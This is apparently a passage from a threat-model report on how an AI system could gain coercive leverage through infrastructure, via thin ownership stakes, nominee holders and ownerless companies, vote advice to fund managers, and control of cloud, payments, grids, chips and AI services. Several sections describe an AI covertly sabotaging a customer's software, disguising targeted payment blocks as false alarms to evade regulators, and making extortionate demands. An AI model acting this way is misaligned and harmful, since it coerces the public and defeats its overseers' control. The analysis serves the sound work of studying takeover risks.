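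Drivers could still use Enel's app on their phones, so Android Auto was not a chokepoint for car charging. Since this ruling, a European order to share such a platform is even weaker evidence that people could not manage without it. The exception may still matter for AI, because companies build cloud platforms and payment networks largely for others to use. If a dominant company's AI operator shut a competitor out of such a platform or network, the company would probably face the easier test, whether or not the competitor had alternatives.

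### Competitors and everybody else

Apart from the ski mountains, all of these facilities were physically possible to duplicate, but money, time and permission stood in the way. Permission was a surprisingly large obstacle: Illinois banned competing bridges, regulators would not have approved a second set of telephone lines, and the threat of a lawsuit could stop a town from selling bonds. A government that wanted a substitute badly enough could remove many of these obstacles, so replacement in an emergency might be faster than the court records suggest. But the government could do little to shorten the time needed to lay cable or build a bridge.

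The doctrine protects competitors from exclusion, so judges applying it do not ask whether the owner could coerce a whole society. A waterworks that supplies every home in a city and has no competitors would seldom face an essential-facilities lawsuit, although its customers depend on it far more than anyone depends on a joint ski ticket. The absence of such cases is not evidence that whoever ran the waterworks would lack leverage.

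The owners in these cases were also companies that had property to lose, fought in court, and could expect the state to enforce the result. An AI system that ran a facility for such a company would be in a similar position as long as it followed the company's instructions. If it did not, an order to share the facility would work only to the extent that the owner could take back control, and no judge in these cases had to consider whether an owner could do so.

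Courts are also slow. The government took from November 1905 to April 1912 to win its suit against the Terminal Railroad Association, longer than the Illinois Traction System took to get its bridge.

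## Whether a small ownership stake is enough for control

Any of the Terminal Railroad Association's fourteen owners could veto a new member, although with equal shares each would have held only about 7 percent. The veto came from the association's rules. In an ordinary company, a 7 percent stake carries 7 percent of the votes, and whether those votes can decide anything depends on who holds the rest.

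An ownership stake combines a right to part of a company's income with a right to vote, mainly on who sits on its board, but these rights can be separated. Some companies issue one class of shares with ten votes each and another with none. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2009) notes that companies have great freedom in how they assign votes to shares, so researchers can measure ownership but can only estimate control. Fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard separate the two rights on a very large scale. *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers* (Bua, Dosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the clients whose savings buy the shares receive the gains and bear the risks, while the manager controls the votes.

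An AI system that wanted leverage over a town would need a majority of the shareholder votes but not most of the income from the shares. It would therefore look for ways to get that majority while buying as few shares as possible.

### Making a stake go further

One way to control a company with a small stake is through a pyramid of holding companies. Suppose the bridge company is worth $100 million. A holding company owns 51 percent of it, a second holding company owns 51 percent of the first, and an investor owns 51 percent of the second. The investor can outvote everyone else at each level and so chooses the bridge company's board. But the investor is entitled to only 51 percent of 51 percent of 51 percent of the bridge's income, which is 13 percent. If the holding companies own nothing else and have no debts, the investor's stake is worth about $13 million, and other shareholders own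 the remaining $87 million.

People have controlled real infrastructure this way. *The network of global corporate control - revisited* (Glattfelder, 2011), a blog post answering critics of a later study, gives the example of Marco Tronchetti Provera, who controlled Telecom Italia, one of the world's largest telephone companies, through a pyramid that needed very little of his own capital. A pyramid is vulnerable because the investor needs control at every level. Anyone who wins a majority of either holding company takes over everything below it.

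Low turnout also helps. If the holders of only 60 percent of the shares vote, 31 percent of the shares is a majority of the votes cast. An investor who could count on that turnout at all three levels of the pyramid would control the bridge with a claim to only 3 percent of its income. But if the other shareholders heard that someone meant to use the bridge to threaten the town, many who usually ignore the annual meeting would vote. At 80 percent turnout, the same 31 percent of the shares is only 39 percent of the votes. In Britain, anyone who acquires 30 percent of a listed company's votes must also offer to buy out all the other shareholders.

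A large holder can also have more influence than its share of the votes suggests when everyone else's holdings are tiny. A common measure of this influence is the index Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised in 1954. If shareholders back a proposal one at a time in random order, the one whose votes take the total past one half is decisive. The index defines a shareholder's power as its chance of being decisive.

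Suppose an investor holds 20 percent of the bridge company and thousands of people hold tiny amounts of the other 80 percent. The investor is decisive if the people ahead in the line hold between 30 and 50 percent of the shares. They could hold anything from 0 to 80 percent, and every amount is equally likely, so the investor's chance is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. For any stake $w$ below one half, the same reasoning gives

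$$\text{power} = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A third of the shares therefore gives half the power, while 5 percent of the shares gives only 5.3 percent. If only 60 percent of the shares vote, a 20 percent stake is a third of the votes cast, so it also gives half the power.

The formula no longer holds when there are other large shareholders. *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023) gives an example in which three shareholders have 45, 45 and 10 percent. Any two of them make a majority, so each has a third of the power, including the one with 10 percent. But if one of the larger shareholders had 51 percent, the one with 10 percent would have no power. The index assumes that shareholders join a coalition in random order, whatever the proposal. That is reasonable for measuring a voting system, but it makes the index a poor forecast of how shareholders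 would treat an investor they distrusted.

A shareholder with a very small stake can gain influence by persuading larger shareholders. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, got three of its candidates elected to the twelve-member board because large fund managers voted for them. An AI system with a trivial stake and a good argument might do the same. However, Engine No. 1 argued that its candidates would make ExxonMobil more valuable, and few shareholders would knowingly back a plan to extort their company's customers.

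### The 737 holders

*The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that a few shareholders control a great deal. The paper selected 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 version of Orbis, a commercial database of companies and their owners. These were, broadly, companies that held at least 10 percent of the shares of companies in more than one country. The paper then traced ownership up to these corporations' shareholders and down to their subsidiaries, which produced a network of about 600,000 members and a million ownership links.

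The study's main method for turning ownership into control gives complete control of a company to anyone with more than half its shares and none to anyone else. Vitali and colleagues multiplied control of each company by its revenue and added this up along the chains of ownership. They found that 737 holders had 80 percent of the control over the corporations' revenue. Of these, 147 belonged to a core of companies that owned much of one another, and those 147 had nearly 40 percent of the control. Three-quarters of the core were financial companies. The top holders had about ten times as much control as would be expected from their wealth.

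The count of 737 changed little under other voting rules. The researchers counted 763 holders when they gave each shareholder control in proportion to its stake, and 648 when they gave extra weight to the largest shareholder.

The study describes the world just before the financial crisis. Lehman Brothers ranked 34th, but any control it had did not secure it a rescue the following year. *The architecture of power* follows the network from 2007 to 2012 and finds that the core as a whole kept about a quarter of total influence through the crisis.

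These figures measure control over companies' revenue, not leverage over the people who depend on those companies. Walmart was among the largest corporations by revenue but scored zero because it held no shares in other transnational corporations. A company that owned the only bridge into a town, and nothing else, would also score zero.

### Are savings the same as control?

Many critics objected that the study had mistaken managing other people's savings for having power over companies. One reader with more than 20 years in finance commented under Glattfelder's post that funds own these shares because they are in the index the funds are judged against, and that most fund managers don't try to influence companies.

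Glattfelder replied that the figures show potential power. A manager who chooses to be passive could become active at any time, and American funds that are passive at home have been more assertive in Europe. Managers can also press privately for changes such as job cuts, without a vote. He added that only 49 of the 737 holders were mutual funds.

That last argument is weak. The 49 are only the firms whose industry code in the database marks them as mutual funds. Vanguard, Capital Group and Fidelity's parent company were all in the top ten but had other codes. The list also includes at least one institution that holds a great many shares but has almost no say in how they are voted. The Depository Trust Company, ranked 39th, keeps shares on behalf of banks and brokers and passes the votes on to them.

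Glattfelder's point about potential power is better, and the ExxonMobil vote later showed that fund managers can change a board when they want to. But 147 institutions acting together would have far more power than any one of them. Barclays, at the top of the list, had about 4 percent of total control. Vitali and colleagues wrote that no study had shown, or ruled out, that the core had ever acted as a bloc.

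### What later studies changed

Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020), in *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, also found a technical problem with the 2011 method. If a parent company owns a majority of a subsidiary, and the subsidiary owns a majority of the bridge company, the method assigns complete control of the bridge company to both. It can also assign no control to an investor who has a majority of the votes, such as one who owns 30 percent of the bridge company and a majority of another company that owns 25 percent of the bridge company, and can therefore cast 55 percent of the votes.

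Mizuno and colleagues used a version of the Shapley-Shubik index that follows votes through chains of companies, and applied it to 49 million companies in 2016. China's government ranked first, and seven of the top twenty holders were governments. BlackRock had the most power by direct holdings alone, but ranked 31,340th once the calculation passed its power up to its own shareholders.

Three years later, the same researchers published a measure that also assigns power to companies in the middle of a chain of ownership. Using data from December 2020, BlackRock ranked third, behind China's government and an agency owned by that government. BlackRock had almost no power on the older measure in the same data, so the change of method explains its higher ranking. The researchers defend the new measure by pointing out that nobody owns enough of BlackRock to tell its managers what to do. Kuwait's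 government, BlackRock's most powerful shareholder, had only about a 14 percent chance of being decisive.

An AI system would more plausibly work inside a fund manager than own one. If the managers of a widely held company can vote as they like, any system they rely on to decide their votes has some of that freedom too.

Other studies confirm that control is concentrated but don't show that small stakes produce it. *Global Ownership and Hierarchies of Firms* (Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli, 2018) found that, among 53.5 million companies in 2015, fewer than 1 percent of parent companies controlled more than half of global sales. But these parent companies include groups such as Microsoft, which holds a majority stake in most of its 389 subsidiaries.

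Fund managers' holdings have grown since then. Bua and colleagues find that 426 asset managers held 39 percent of the shares of the world's billion-dollar companies in June 2025, up from 32 percent in 2013. The four largest managers' share rose from 9 to 15 percent. Together, the managers held about a third of the shares of electricity companies and two-fifths of those of gas and water companies, but less than a fifth of those of banks. Bua and colleagues don't establish how managers use the votes that come with these shares.

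In *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI*, Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues (2026) adapted Mizuno's measures to calculate who controls a particular company. They found that a private investment firm with about 3.4 percent of the Italian bank UniCredit had about 64 percent of the control. The formula for one large holder among many tiny ones would give the firm only 3.5 percent. Nearly all the difference comes from ownership links with UniCredit's other shareholders, and from the assumption that whoever is decisive in a company commands all its votes. Pannone and colleagues say the result is partly an artefact of missing information. The private firm doesn't disclose its owners, so the calculation can't trace control beyond it, and their other measure traces most of the influence to a second fund manager in which the firm holds shares.

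They also studied Enel, Italy's main electricity company. The Italian state owns 23.6 percent of it, and more than half of the shares belong to investors whom the data don't identify. If these investors act independently, the state has complete control. If the private shareholders already in the data own all the missing shares in equal parts, they together dominate the company. The simple formula would give the state 31 percent of the power. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing measures into six families, each based on a different definition of power. A figure like 64 percent is not a forecast of who would win a vote.

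### What stops small holders in critical infrastructure

The simplest obstacle to a small holder is a dominant owner, and infrastructure companies often have one, usually a government, a family or another company. In 2023 Covalis, a hedge fund with a small stake in the Italian energy company Enel, put up its own candidates for the board, but the Italian government's candidates won the most votes. Dominant owners may also refuse to sell. *Mapping Corporate Ownership and Control Changes for Public and Private Companies*, which covers 375,634 European firms from 2015 to 2022, finds that about 8 percent changed owners each year, but states and families were less willing than others to sell to foreigners.

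Governments can also keep a veto after selling most of a company by holding a golden share, which lets them block certain decisions however few other shares they have. The British government has one in NATS, the country's air traffic control company, alongside a 49 percent stake. It once had another in BAA, which ran Heathrow airport, and BAA's rules barred anyone else from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. The European Court of Justice ruled against the BAA arrangements in 2003 because they restricted the free movement of capital, so governments cannot always rely on golden shares to keep control.

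Many infrastructure companies need a licence, and regulators can set conditions on who owns them. In the European Union, anyone who wants 10 percent of a bank needs the supervisor's approval first. American energy regulators have let BlackRock and Vanguard buy large stakes in electricity companies on condition that they don't try to control those companies. Governments can also screen investments for national security risks, including some that would give the buyer only a minority stake.

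Italy has used such powers without being a major shareholder. In 2025, UniCredit tried to buy a competing bank, Banco BPM. The government imposed conditions under a law on strategic companies, and UniCredit withdrew its offer. The investment firm with 64 percent of the control in the model could not have prevented that.

Disclosure rules make it harder to build up a stake in secret. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, and people who act together must count their shares together. Six people with 4.9 percent each would hold 29 percent, which gives two-fifths of the power in the simple voting model. They would be breaking the law if they hid their agreement, but a regulator would still have to discover it, which is difficult when shares are held through chains of companies. Rungi and colleagues found that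 about a quarter of foreign-controlled subsidiaries looked domestic until someone traced the owners of their owners.

Even a large stake doesn't by itself let its holder operate the machinery. China's state grid company owns 40 percent of the company that runs the Philippine power grid, and Mizuno and colleagues quote Philippine senators who fear that China could shut the grid off in a conflict. If two other shareholders had 30 percent each and often disagreed, the Chinese company would have a third of the voting power, but it would have none if they always voted together. Either way, shareholders vote on directors and accounts, and those votes can't switch off a grid. The senators' fear makes sense only if the stake also brings access to the grid's controls, through staff, equipment or a contract.

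A small stake in a company that owns a bridge might be most useful to an AI system because directors who would never agree to threaten a town might agree to replace the bridge's control software, especially if the new system was cheaper.

### Whether an AI system could own shares

No major legal system treats an AI system as a person who can own property. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not propose one. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

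Companies are legal persons, however, and the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that an AI system could control one with no human behind it. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, he described a method using a limited liability company, whose owners American law calls members:

1. Someone sets up the company and becomes its only member.
2. This person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the AI system decides.
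3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members and the AI system in charge.

The AI system never becomes a legal person, but the company can own shares, sign contracts and sue. Under a model statute that many American states have followed, a company normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement could override this rule.

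Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, went further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), arguing that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that governments, particularly in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register. A government that banned algorithm-controlled companies would achieve little, because they could move to a country that wanted their registration fees. LoPucki expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to arrest is the greatest advantage.

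Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. Scherer argued that legislators wrote the 90-day rule to give a company time to find a new member, and that a court would be unlikely to let an agreement keep a company going indefinitely without members. His reading seems more natural, though a company could operate for a long time before anyone brought the question to court.

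For chokepoints, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because the larger the stake, the more often a buyer has to identify a human behind the purchase. A company without members could perhaps hold money, and it might buy 1 percent of an electricity company without attracting attention. But if it wanted 10 percent of a bank, the supervisor would ask who was behind it and would be unlikely to accept that nobody was.

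Using a human from the start would be easier. A nominee holds shares in their own name on someone else's behalf, which is legal and very common. HSBC's Australian nominee company, which holds shares for the bank's clients, came 12th in Mizuno and colleagues' 2016 ranking of the world's most powerful shareholders. An AI system could pay a person to hold shares and vote as instructed, and the person might believe the instructions came from an ordinary investor.

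Many countries require companies to name the human who ultimately owns or controls them. A nominee acting for an AI system could lie and give their own name, and even an honest nominee would have nowhere on the form to name the system. In March 2025 the United States exempted its own companies from a national reporting rule of this kind.

The law would favor the nominee over the AI system. The nominee could sell the shares and keep the money, and the AI system would need a company or another human to sue on its behalf. It could offer the nominee regular payments or threaten to reveal something embarrassing, but the nominee could go to the police. The bigger the stake, the more the nominee would gain by keeping it.

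### Control without shares

An AI system needs no stake if it already runs the bridge for its owners or advises shareholders. Fund managers have to vote at thousands of company meetings a year, far more than their staff can study closely. An AI system that recommended votes to the largest managers could affect more elections than it ever could by buying shares. Its influence would last only as long as the managers kept taking its advice. A strange recommendation about an important company would probably make someone look more closely, but a slight preference for directors who favoured more automation might not.

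Lenders and suppliers can have a similar influence. A bank can make a loan conditional on a change of management, and a company that maintains the bridge's control system may know more about that system than the directors do. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside organisations' computer systems.

Shares are also an expensive way to reach a control room. A fifth of a $50 billion electricity company costs $10 billion. In the simple voting model, that buys a quarter of the power to choose the directors. The directors choose the managers, who choose the people and software that run the grid. A software supplier reaches the control room directly, and the electricity company pays for its product.

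## Which kinds of infrastructure meet the tests

The leverage an AI system would gain by controlling infrastructure depends on the sector. Five questions help to compare sectors. How concentrated is control? How long would a replacement take? How fast does harm build up once the service stops? Can whoever controls the service refuse some users while serving others? Who can override their decisions?

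The ability to refuse service selectively matters more than it may seem. If a bridge owner can only close the bridge to everyone, the closure also punishes people who have already given in, may cut off the owner's own supplies, and gives the whole town a reason to call the police immediately. An owner who can turn back only the baker can threaten the baker while everyone else carries on as normal.

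The last two columns of the table separate the harm a complete stoppage could do from the selective threat a holder could keep up for weeks.

| Sector | Concentration | Replacement time | Harm builds up over | Selective refusal | Override | Potential harm | Lasting selective threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement between banks | One main system per currency | Years | Days | By bank | Strong, usually by the central bank | Very high | Low |
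| Card networks and cross-border payments | Two or three organisations | A year or more | Hours to days | By bank, country or person | Strong at home, weak abroad | High | High |
| Cloud and sign-in services | Two leading firms; most customers rely on one | Weeks to years | Hours | By account | Strong at home, weak abroad | High | High |
| Electricity networks | One network per area | 5–15 years | Hours | Mostly by district | Strong while staff can work by hand | Very high | Low |
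| Fixed and mobile networks | A few firms per country | Hours with a second network, otherwise years | Hours | By customer | Strong | High | Low to medium |
| Satellite internet | One leading firm | Years | Minutes for a few users | By terminal or area | Strong at home, weak abroad | Low for most people | High for a few users |
| Advanced chips | Near monopoly at several stages | Years | Months | By customer or country | Can stop sales more easily than restart production | High, but slow | High for a state, medium for an AI system |
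| AI services | Several competing firms | Days to months | Days to months | By customer, or by quality of work | Stops the service too | Medium and rising | Medium and rising |

Card networks, cross-border payments, cloud computing and sign-in services rank high both for the sudden, general harm that losing them could cause and for their usefulness in making threats. Cutting off electricity or settlement between banks could do enormous harm but is a poor tool for a lasting threat. Satellite links and advanced chips are better suited to selective threats than to sudden, general harm. AI services don't rank high on either measure for now.

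### A day without email

The best recent evidence on how fast harm builds up is the outage that began on Thursday 12 November 2026, when people around the world began to lose access to Microsoft 365, the package of email, meetings and documents that many offices rely on. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report, gives the start as 16:20 UTC and the end as 16:10 the next day, ten minutes short of 24 hours. Some people kept partial access.

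Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, counts 7.7 million complaints in 60 hours on Downdetector, a fault-reporting website owned by Kehoe's employer. More than 90 countries and territories had at least 1,000 complaints each. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. Complaint counts indicate how many people noticed a fault, but they are a poor guide to how badly it affected them.

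Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a dormant Windows defect in a configuration that only Microsoft's email service used. The defect surfaced when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft found no sign of a cyberattack and said AI had not caused the outage.

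On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs across the United States. According to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026), a fault in the agency's communications network spread to 17 of its 22 main en-route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic resumed at 8:15. It was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two incompatible types of network equipment. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said investigators had not settled on a cause. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, but according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not cause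 all of them.

More failures followed within days. On 16 November, a software bug kept JPMorgan Chase's customers from logging in or moving money for much of the day, and United Airlines delayed departures because pilots couldn't get the final weights of their aircraft. Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency failed the next day. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them.

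Much of the harm from the Microsoft outage was delay. A hospital that reschedules a procedure on Friday can usually perform it the following week, but not if the outage drags on, so a tenth day would probably do much more harm than the first. Microsoft needed almost a day to restore its own service, with its own engineers and nobody resisting. Taking a service back from a hostile AI system might be quicker, since the owner would at least know what was wrong, or far slower if the system had prepared for it.

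### Cloud and sign-in services

Cloud companies rent out computers and storage that customers reach over the internet. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30–40 percent of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google had 5–10 percent, according to the *Summary of final decision* that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published in July 2025.

These shares are far too small to be near monopolies. The law firm Steptoe's commentary *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* notes that the cloud has no monopoly supplier. According to the formula for a holder's share of supply, a company with 35 percent of the market should have little leverage.

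But that formula assumes that buyers spread their purchases and can shift them, and cloud customers mostly do neither. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* reports the CMA's finding that fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider in a year, and that few use several clouds at once. The regulator blamed charges for moving data out, incompatible systems and a shortage of people who know more than one provider's products. According to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), the CMA said in October 2026 that some of the barriers remained. A company that keeps everything with one provider faces close to 100 percent control, whatever the provider's market share.

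The low rate of switching between cloud providers doesn't show how long a forced move would take, because most customers never have to hurry. The social network Parler had to hurry when AWS stopped hosting it in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and its website returned about five weeks later. A bank with thousands of linked programs would need much longer. If a large provider stopped serving all its customers at once, its competitors would also run out of machines to rent.

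Cloud companies can already cut off individual customers. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. That July, the company suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after new European sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

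In both episodes, a company was obeying governments or trying to. They show that the technical ability exists, and an AI system that managed customers' accounts would have it too. Nayara could seek an override in court because Microsoft does business in India and had something to lose there. An AI system acting against its owner's wishes would not have that reason to obey a court, but the court could still order the owner to act.

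Sign-in services may give a holder even more leverage through control of fewer systems. They check who a person is before letting them into other programs, so whoever runs one can lock people out of payroll, email and building passes without touching any of those. The Terminal Railroad Association had similar leverage over two bridges that were open to everybody, because it controlled the tracks leading to them. The CMA's market shares don't cover sign-in services, so the case for ranking them with the cloud rests on how they work.

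The ability to override an AI system depends heavily on geography. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every British public body depends on large American cloud companies. If an AI system misused one of those clouds, the company's American staff and the American government could act directly. The British government could take over a data centre on its own soil, but the building might be of little use without software and credentials held elsewhere.

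### Payments

Banks settle what they owe each other through a small number of systems. According to the Bank of England, CHAPS carries about 0.5 percent of Britain's payments by number but more than 90 percent by value. A long failure would be very serious, because banks that can't settle their debts soon stop trusting each other.

A short failure does surprisingly little harm. On 20 October 2014 the Bank's settlement system was down for about nine hours. House purchases were delayed, but staff made the most important payments by hand and the Bank settled the rest that evening. Large-value settlement is unusually easy to override because the central bank generally runs the system, knows every member and can lend to a bank whose money is stuck. If an AI system refused one bank's payments, that bank and its counterparties would notice quickly. Settlement therefore scores very high for harm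 but low as a lasting selective threat.

Card payments in Britain and the euro area depend heavily on a few international networks. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found that Visa and Mastercard handle about 95 percent of payments made with British cards. The European Central Bank put international networks' share of euro-area card payments at 61 percent in 2022, and 13 of the 20 countries had no national network to fall back on. Cash is a limited alternative, since it now makes up only about a tenth of British payments.

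Selective refusal is a normal part of running payment systems. Card systems routinely decline individual payments that look fraudulent, and SWIFT has disconnected banks in particular countries. In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations. Russians could no longer use their cards abroad, but payments inside Russia continued because a national system had processed them since 2015.

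An AI system that screened payments for fraud could repeatedly block those of one politician or company and make this look like a run of false alarms, which would help it hide from regulators. But to gain leverage it would have to make a demand, and the target could then complain. If the target's bank controlled the screening, the bank could approve the payments by hand. It can do less when the screening belongs to a foreign network, which is why this row of the table ranks above domestic settlement.

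### Electricity

Power failures do more harm in a short time than failures in any other sector in the table. On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some places had no power for four days. The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated it reported estimates of $4–10 billion for US losses. About 40 million of those affected lived in the United States, so the loss was roughly $100 to $250 per person, or what an average American then produced in one to two days.

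A blackout therefore costs a place roughly what it would have produced during that time. By comparison, near-complete control of a country's foreign finance threatened only about 7 percent of income in the worked example based on Clayton and colleagues' formula. The task force's figure also leaves out deaths. Public health researchers Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where most people had electricity again within about a day.

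Control of a power grid is highly concentrated because building a second grid next to the first rarely makes sense. The International Energy Agency says that new grid infrastructure often takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete. Hospitals and data centres have generators, but these protect only their owners until the fuel runs out.

Electricity is a poor selective weapon. A network operator can disconnect districts in turn, as operators do when supply runs short, but a ministry usually shares its lines with shops and flats, which would lose power too. That would give residents a reason to side with the ministry. Cutting power over a wider area would also endanger the AI system's own data centres.

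Override is also strong. Power stations and substations are physical, staffed sites, and American law lets the energy secretary order companies to generate and deliver power in an emergency. In December 2015, an attack on Ukrainian power companies left about 225,000 customers without electricity. Staff still knew how to switch the equipment by hand, so they went out and restored supply within hours. A grid company that had lost those skills would deserve a higher score in the last column.

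Electricity ranks low for a lasting, selective threat, but a national government might still give in to a single demand backed by a threat against the whole grid if it believed that it couldn't regain control for a week.

### Communications and satellites

Most countries have several mobile networks and more than one way to reach the internet, so a customer who has paid for a second connection can switch within minutes. Undersea cables carry about 99 percent of international data, according to the International Telecommunication Union, but a single cable is usually not a chokepoint. Ships, anchors and earthquakes damage cables between 150 and 200 times a year, and few people notice because traffic takes other routes. Tonga was an exception because it had only one international cable, and repairs took five weeks after a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022.

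Whether this sector meets the tests varies by place more than it does for any other sector, and it also varies by user. The FAA's contractor ran a specialised network, and airlines with plenty of ordinary internet access still couldn't fly without it. Operators can disconnect a single customer, but governments license them and can reach most of their equipment, so the lasting threat is low to medium.

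SpaceX's Starlink is the clear leader in satellite internet. By the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's count, its satellites made up about two-thirds of all working satellites in 2025. An outage would barely affect most households in rich countries, but it would immediately affect ships, remote villages and armies. SpaceX can also affect military operations by choosing where to offer service. In 2023 Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, confirmed that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

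Ukraine couldn't override that refusal, because no government can send police to seize a satellite. The United States could have tried, because SpaceX is an American company with large government contracts. An AI system that assigned Starlink coverage would have leverage over Ukraine's army but hardly any over Switzerland.

### Advanced chips

The chip industry is more concentrated than every other sector except electricity and settlement. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and manufacturing is in some respects even more concentrated. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips in 2022 and South Korea had the rest. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Building replacement capacity is slow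 even with generous subsidies. Taiwan's TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

A chip that has already left the factory keeps working. If all chip deliveries stopped tomorrow, today's data centres would still be running next month, but customers would miss out on growth in computing capacity. Carmakers and other manufacturers would suffer sooner. The US Commerce Department found that the median manufacturer's stock of important chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. But those were mostly older types of chip, which more factories can make.

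Governments can withhold chips very selectively, as the United States has done to China since 2022. It is less clear what an AI system would have to control to do the same. It might schedule a factory's production or decide which customers get scarce supplies, but thousands of people work in and around the plant and would notice shipments going to the wrong place. An AI system is also unlikely to cut off the world's chip supply for long, because it needs chips to run.

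Override is unusually weak for chip factories because soldiers can occupy one in an hour but can't make chips. If the plant's own software had become essential to running it, the government would still face a long repair after seizing it. The threat could therefore outlast the seizure, which is why chips get a medium score for an AI system rather than a low one.

### AI services

On present evidence, no single AI service is a chokepoint for society as a whole. Customers can choose among several good suppliers of AI models. A person who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another in a minute, and even the Pentagon needed only about seven months to replace Claude.

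People do depend on these services more each year. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) includes failures of both Claude and Google's Gemini. British regulators have been slower to treat AI companies as infrastructure. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could hit many financial firms at once. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists nine such suppliers. Four are cloud providers, and none mainly makes AI models. That may be as much because banks adopted AI recently as because they rely on it little.

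Selective refusal is easier with AI services than with any other kind of infrastructure, because an AI service deals with each customer separately and can do worse work without stopping. An AI that writes software for two competing hauliers could give one of them programs that were slightly slower and full of small faults, and that haulier would probably blame its own managers. The AI could use such sabotage to weaken a target before making a demand.

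Override also works differently for AI models. When constables retake the bridge, traffic flows again. If a model starts making demands, its maker can end its control by switching it off, but customers then lose the model's work, which is what the model threatened. The maker can restore an earlier version, and customers can go to a competitor, so the loss may be small today. It would be large only if every available model had the same problem, as when all the town's bridge controllers stopped together.

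### When the backup fails too

A second supplier is the usual defence against all of this. It works well against independent failures but much less well against failures with a common cause.

Suppose each of two suppliers is down on 1 percent of days. If their failures are independent, both are down on 0.01 percent of days, or once in about 27 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each supplier's failures come from something they share, such as a power grid or a piece of software. Let $s$ be the chance that the shared thing fails on a given day and $q$ the chance that one supplier fails for its own reasons. Then

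$$P(\text{both down}) = s + (1-s)\,q^2$$

With $s$ at 0.1 percent and $q$ at about 0.9 percent, each supplier is still down on 1 percent of days, but both are down together on 0.108 percent of days, or about once every two and a half years. That is almost eleven times as often as if their failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the joint failures, though only about a tenth of each supplier's own. Reliability engineers have worried about such shared causes since the 1970s, mainly in nuclear power stations.

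Recent failures show how varied a shared dependency can be. In October 2026 a power fault at Google's London cloud disrupted services for about six hours, and Haranas lists Royal Mail, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut among the businesses affected. A customer who banked with HSBC and kept a Revolut account as a backup could have had trouble with both. Two years earlier, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, both in offices and in clouds run by different companies, so using two clouds did not help a firm that ran CrowdStrike's software on both.

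In July 2022, a network outage at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers. The Interac debit system relied on Rogers and went down nationwide, so even shoppers whose phones still worked couldn't pay by debit card. An independent review for the Canadian regulator found that Rogers' engineers had also lost access to the network they used to manage the equipment. An override can fail in the same way if the people who must carry it out have to sign in through the service they are trying to take back.

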